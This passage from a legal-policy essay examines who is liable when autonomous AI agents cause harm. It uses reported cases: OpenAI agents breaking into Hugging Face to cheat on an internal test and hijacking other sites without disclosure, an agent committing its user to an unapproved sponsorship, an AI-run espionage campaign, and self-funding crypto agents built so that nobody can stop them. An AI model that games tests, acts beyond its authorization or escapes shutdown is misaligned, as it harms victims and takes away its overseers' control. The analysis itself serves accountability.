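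The main obstacle to charges is that the federal anti-hacking law punishes intentional access. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, doubts that prosecutors could attribute an agent's intentions to the company (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create such models to commit crimes.

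Others think the companies are being treated too leniently. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that if the reports on the incident replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee," they would read like an indictment. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju argues that only the first company to have such an incident could claim not to have known it was possible. Both appear in CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the anti-hacking law to "AI agent operators."

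A beneficiary penalty would add nothing here, because there was no profit to disgorge and a fine based on gain would be zero. OpenAI was the developer, operator and client, so there was no need to choose among them. It could have prevented the intrusion by containing the test better, and it has the money to pay for the harm. Ordinary negligence law fits this case, and the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that it can push companies toward stronger testing, as it has in computer security.

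Liability may also lead companies to look less hard for such incidents. Ramakrishnan argues in the Yale Journal on Regulation that it discourages AI developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, much as heavy fines can discourage a company from monitoring its staff. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May, and that OpenAI disclosed neither incident until outside researchers found it. According to the summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose them. Laws in California, New York and Illinois cover incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or that involve certain kinds of dangerous deception. A duty to report smaller intrusions would give investigators a starting point when nobody profits and there are no payments to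 trace.

### Detours and frolics

The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* observes that OpenAI would be automatically liable if its employees had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal test. The classic statement of the limit on an employer's liability comes from the English case *Joel v Morison* (1834). A servant driving his master's cart went out of his way to visit somebody and knocked down a pedestrian. The judge told the jury that the master was liable if the servant had made a detour while on the master's business, but not if he was "on a frolic of his own." The jury found the master liable.

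Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, applies the distinction to AI agents. A court would check the agent's logs for a chain of steps connecting the harmful act to the user's goal. If there is none, the agent was on a frolic. The user would owe nothing, and the developer would be strictly liable for a design that allowed the frolic. If there is a chain but the user never approved the harmful step, Yao compares the user to the client of an independent contractor. Liability would usually fall on whoever built or deployed an agent that could take such a step without asking.

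Yao's example of an unapproved step is an agent that Sebastian Heyneman asked to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight it agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman could not pay, and ended up spending nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The sponsorship was an unauthorized means to an authorized end. By the same test, so was the theft of the Hugging Face answers. Yao thinks Shambaugh's case began as authorized work and drifted away from it. Yao would base the operator's share of the blame on how much autonomy they knowingly granted and whether they ignored warnings.

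The comparison with a frolic has a weakness. An employee on a frolic serves their own interests, and the employer can do little about it. An AI agent runs on the operator's account and at the operator's expense until somebody stops it, so excusing the operator would excuse the person best able to stop it.

Under the contractor comparison, as under other tests based on control, a client benefits from leaving the method to somebody else. *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025) warns that organizations could profit from an agent's work and then cite its independence to avoid paying for the harm. Yao argues that users who knowingly grant blanket authority should bear part of the fault. Lawfare suggests that users' responsibility should grow with their ability to judge the risks. Under that principle, a marketing company would have less excuse than Heyneman.

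Suppose the supplement seller's contract had forbidden messages without consent, but the operator's agents ran short of names and sent the million messages anyway. A court that followed the fax case of Jerry Clark, who paid only for the faxes he had ordered, would let the seller keep its $50,000 profit. It would be better to make the seller give up the profit, with no further penalty, and make the operator pay for the $200,000 of harm. The seller would then not profit if its instructions were ignored. But losing the profit would not be enough to deter a seller that had forbidden unlawful messages only on paper, so a court would have to ask whether the seller had checked that the operator was complying.

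### The EU's revised product rules

A rule that makes developers liable for a dangerous design can apply even if nobody benefited. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, sets such a rule for products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes the manufacturer pay for damage caused by a defect without proof of fault. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively hard to prove, the court presumes the defect once the claimant shows that it is likely, though the manufacturer can rebut the presumption.

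The directive would still have done little for the victims described here. Only human beings can claim under it, so Hugging Face could not. It covers death, injury, damaged property, and the loss of data not used for professional work, but not damage to reputation or wasted time. Shambaugh could therefore have claimed only for medically recognized psychological harm, and the supplement recipients could not have claimed at all. The directive also excludes free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, an exclusion that may cover OpenClaw. The directive will probably matter more when an agent deletes personal data, such as family photographs.

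The European Commission had also proposed a directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act shifts liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle is autonomous enough, according to a policy brief from interface. That suits a car, whose occupant may play no part in driving it, but an operator who chooses an AI agent's goal, tools and permissions has more influence over what happens.

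### Clients beyond reach

Sometimes the client wanted the act and gained from it, but no court can make the client pay. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic announced that it had disrupted what it believed was the first largely autonomous cyber-espionage campaign, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Discovery of Autonomous AI Espionage Raises Legal and Regulatory Questions* (2025). Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

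Foreign states are immune from most lawsuits in American courts. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), an American accused Ethiopia's government of infecting his computer with spyware. A federal appeals court dismissed his claim because the wrong had not taken place entirely in the United States. A government can respond with sanctions or criminal charges against individual hackers, but these seldom compensate the victims.

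Anthropic could intervene because the spies were using its models. Such a developer can often stop the harm at the lowest cost, and it can afford to compensate victims. But holding it liable regardless of its precautions would make it pay for a crime it had worked to prevent. It would be fairer to require developers to watch for such campaigns and cut them off, and to let victims sue those that ignored the signs. If the spies had used an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer could have cut them off, and the victims would have had to rely on their own defenses.

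Foreign sellers are easier to deal with because they need local help to reach their customers. Under the EU directive, if a manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative in the EU, or, if there is neither, the company that stores and ships the product. If none of these can be identified, a distributor is liable unless, within a month of being asked, it names one of them or its own supplier. The same applies to an online marketplace that leads shoppers to think it is the seller.

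These rules would help a European customer poisoned by a foreign supplement, but not someone who received one of a million messages advertising it. A legislature could write a similar rule for advertising, making a marketplace liable for a foreign seller's unlawful messages unless it names a seller the authorities can reach.

Such a rule could hurt honest foreign sellers. Suppose 1 in 100 foreign sellers runs an unlawful campaign, the authorities trace 5 percent of those campaigns to the seller, and the marketplace owes $4 million each time. The marketplace then expects to lose $2,000 per foreign seller. If it can't tell which sellers are honest, it will turn away every foreign seller that brings in less than $2,000 in commission, and about 99 percent of those will have done nothing wrong. Closing sellers' accounts after a proven violation, as the card networks did with spam sellers, does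 less damage to other sellers but comes too late to protect the first victims.

### Agents that hold money and have no owner

An agent may also have no client who can be found. Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* describes how an owner might die or deliberately set an agent free, or how the chain of agents creating other agents might grow too long to trace. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) gives the example of Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 whose agents have their own cryptocurrency wallets, issue tokens to cover their running costs and create successors. The secure hardware used for such agents can seal a wallet's keys so that even the person who launched the agent cannot get them.

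*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a wallet does not make an agent independent, since whoever runs the servers or the model can still shut it down. According to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent's expected revenue would also have to cover its costs, and it would have to be able to start new copies faster than anyone takes them down. The paper cites an agent that earned about $200 in a week, during which it wrote more than 2,000 blog posts, and a model that costs about $1 an hour to run. An agent that earned that much and ran that model nonstop would pay about $168 a week and clear about $32. Agents have become more capable since, and costs have fallen.

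Qu and colleagues also describe three ways to divide the money between the agents and the person who launched them, and the choice among them determines whether there is a beneficiary to penalize.

| Arrangement | Who gains | Whom a beneficiary penalty could reach |
|---|---|---|
| One wallet, shared with the person who launched the agents | That person | That person |
| Each agent has a wallet and passes on part of its surplus | That person, in part | That person |
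| Each agent keeps everything it earns | No human | Nobody |

They expect the first two to appear earlier, because people have more reason to launch an agent that pays them. An owner who wanted to escape liability could choose the third, but would have to give up the profit.

Some writers would make the agent itself pay. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes starting with a human sponsor who bears full liability, then gradually moving to insurance and collateral that agents post in cryptocurrency. Roman law had something similar. According to *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026), a master who gave a slave a fund to trade with was liable for the slave's dealings up to the value of the fund, or in full for dealings he had ordered.

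Collateral would work only if there were enough to cover the harm. An agent that cleared $32 a week would need about 120 years to save the $200,000 needed in the supplement case. Somebody else would have to put up the money, and that person could be identified and held liable in the ordinary way. Insurance could cover the gap, but Pearson notes that an insurer needs an agent's record of causing harm to set a premium, and an agent able to drop its legal identity after a claim could also drop that record.

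In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) would instead give ownerless agents new owners. If nobody can trace an agent on a cloud provider's servers to an owner, it would belong to the first person to gain control of it, and the government or charities could pay a bounty for taking over agents not worth having. Fagan is mainly concerned with untaxed income, but victims would also have somebody to sue. The new owner should probably be liable only for what the agent does after they gain control, because few people would take over an agent that came with a $200,000 debt.

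Platforms may be the best remaining target once an agent is no longer under anyone's control, since the agent needs computing power to do anything. Pearson takes up a suggestion by the economist Shruti Rajagopalan, who compares an unregistered agent to a ship without a nationality. Law-abiding providers could presume such an agent unlawful and refuse to serve it. This would not stop agents that run on private hardware or use stolen credentials, but it would make operating without an owner more expensive.

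Harm is easiest to prevent before the launch, when one person can still decide to keep a way of stopping the agent. Someone who deliberately launches an agent that nobody can stop should be liable for the harm it does, even if they never make money from it. This rule would remove any advantage in choosing the third arrangement in the table, but it would not help if the launcher had died and left no estate.

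### Is the developer a beneficiary?

In most of these cases the developer is the party that is easiest to find and most able to pay, so people may want to call it a beneficiary too. Suppose the supplement operator paid an AI company $300 to use its model for the million messages. That gain, however small, would make the company a beneficiary. A company that charges by usage also has some reason to build agents that work longer and stop less often to ask permission. Diamantis's argument that those who share in the gains should share in the losses seems to apply to such a company.

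The objection is that the electricity company, the operator's landlord and the bank that handled the $5,000 payment would then be beneficiaries too. If selling an ordinary service to a wrongdoer makes someone a beneficiary, the term no longer helps a court choose among them, and the court will probably choose whoever has the most money. The size of the gain doesn't help a court set the penalty either. Taking back the $300 the company earned from the campaign would change nothing, while a $4 million fine would be more than 13,000 times that amount.

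Copyright law offers a way to draw the line. It makes a business liable for customers' infringement if the business could supervise them and profits directly from the infringement. In *Sony Music v. Cox* (2024), a federal appeals court held that an internet provider did not profit directly from its customers' piracy, because they paid the same monthly fee whether or not they pirated music. An AI company that charges by usage is a slightly harder case, since it earns more when operators send more messages. But it charges the same for lawful and unlawful messages, so its income doesn't depend on anybody breaking the law.

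A developer that took a tenth of its agents' sales would profit directly when unlawful messages reached more buyers, and its sales records would show which campaigns were doing unusually well. A rule that penalizes companies for what they should have known about, like the one Congress wrote for email, could apply to that developer without also applying to the electricity company.
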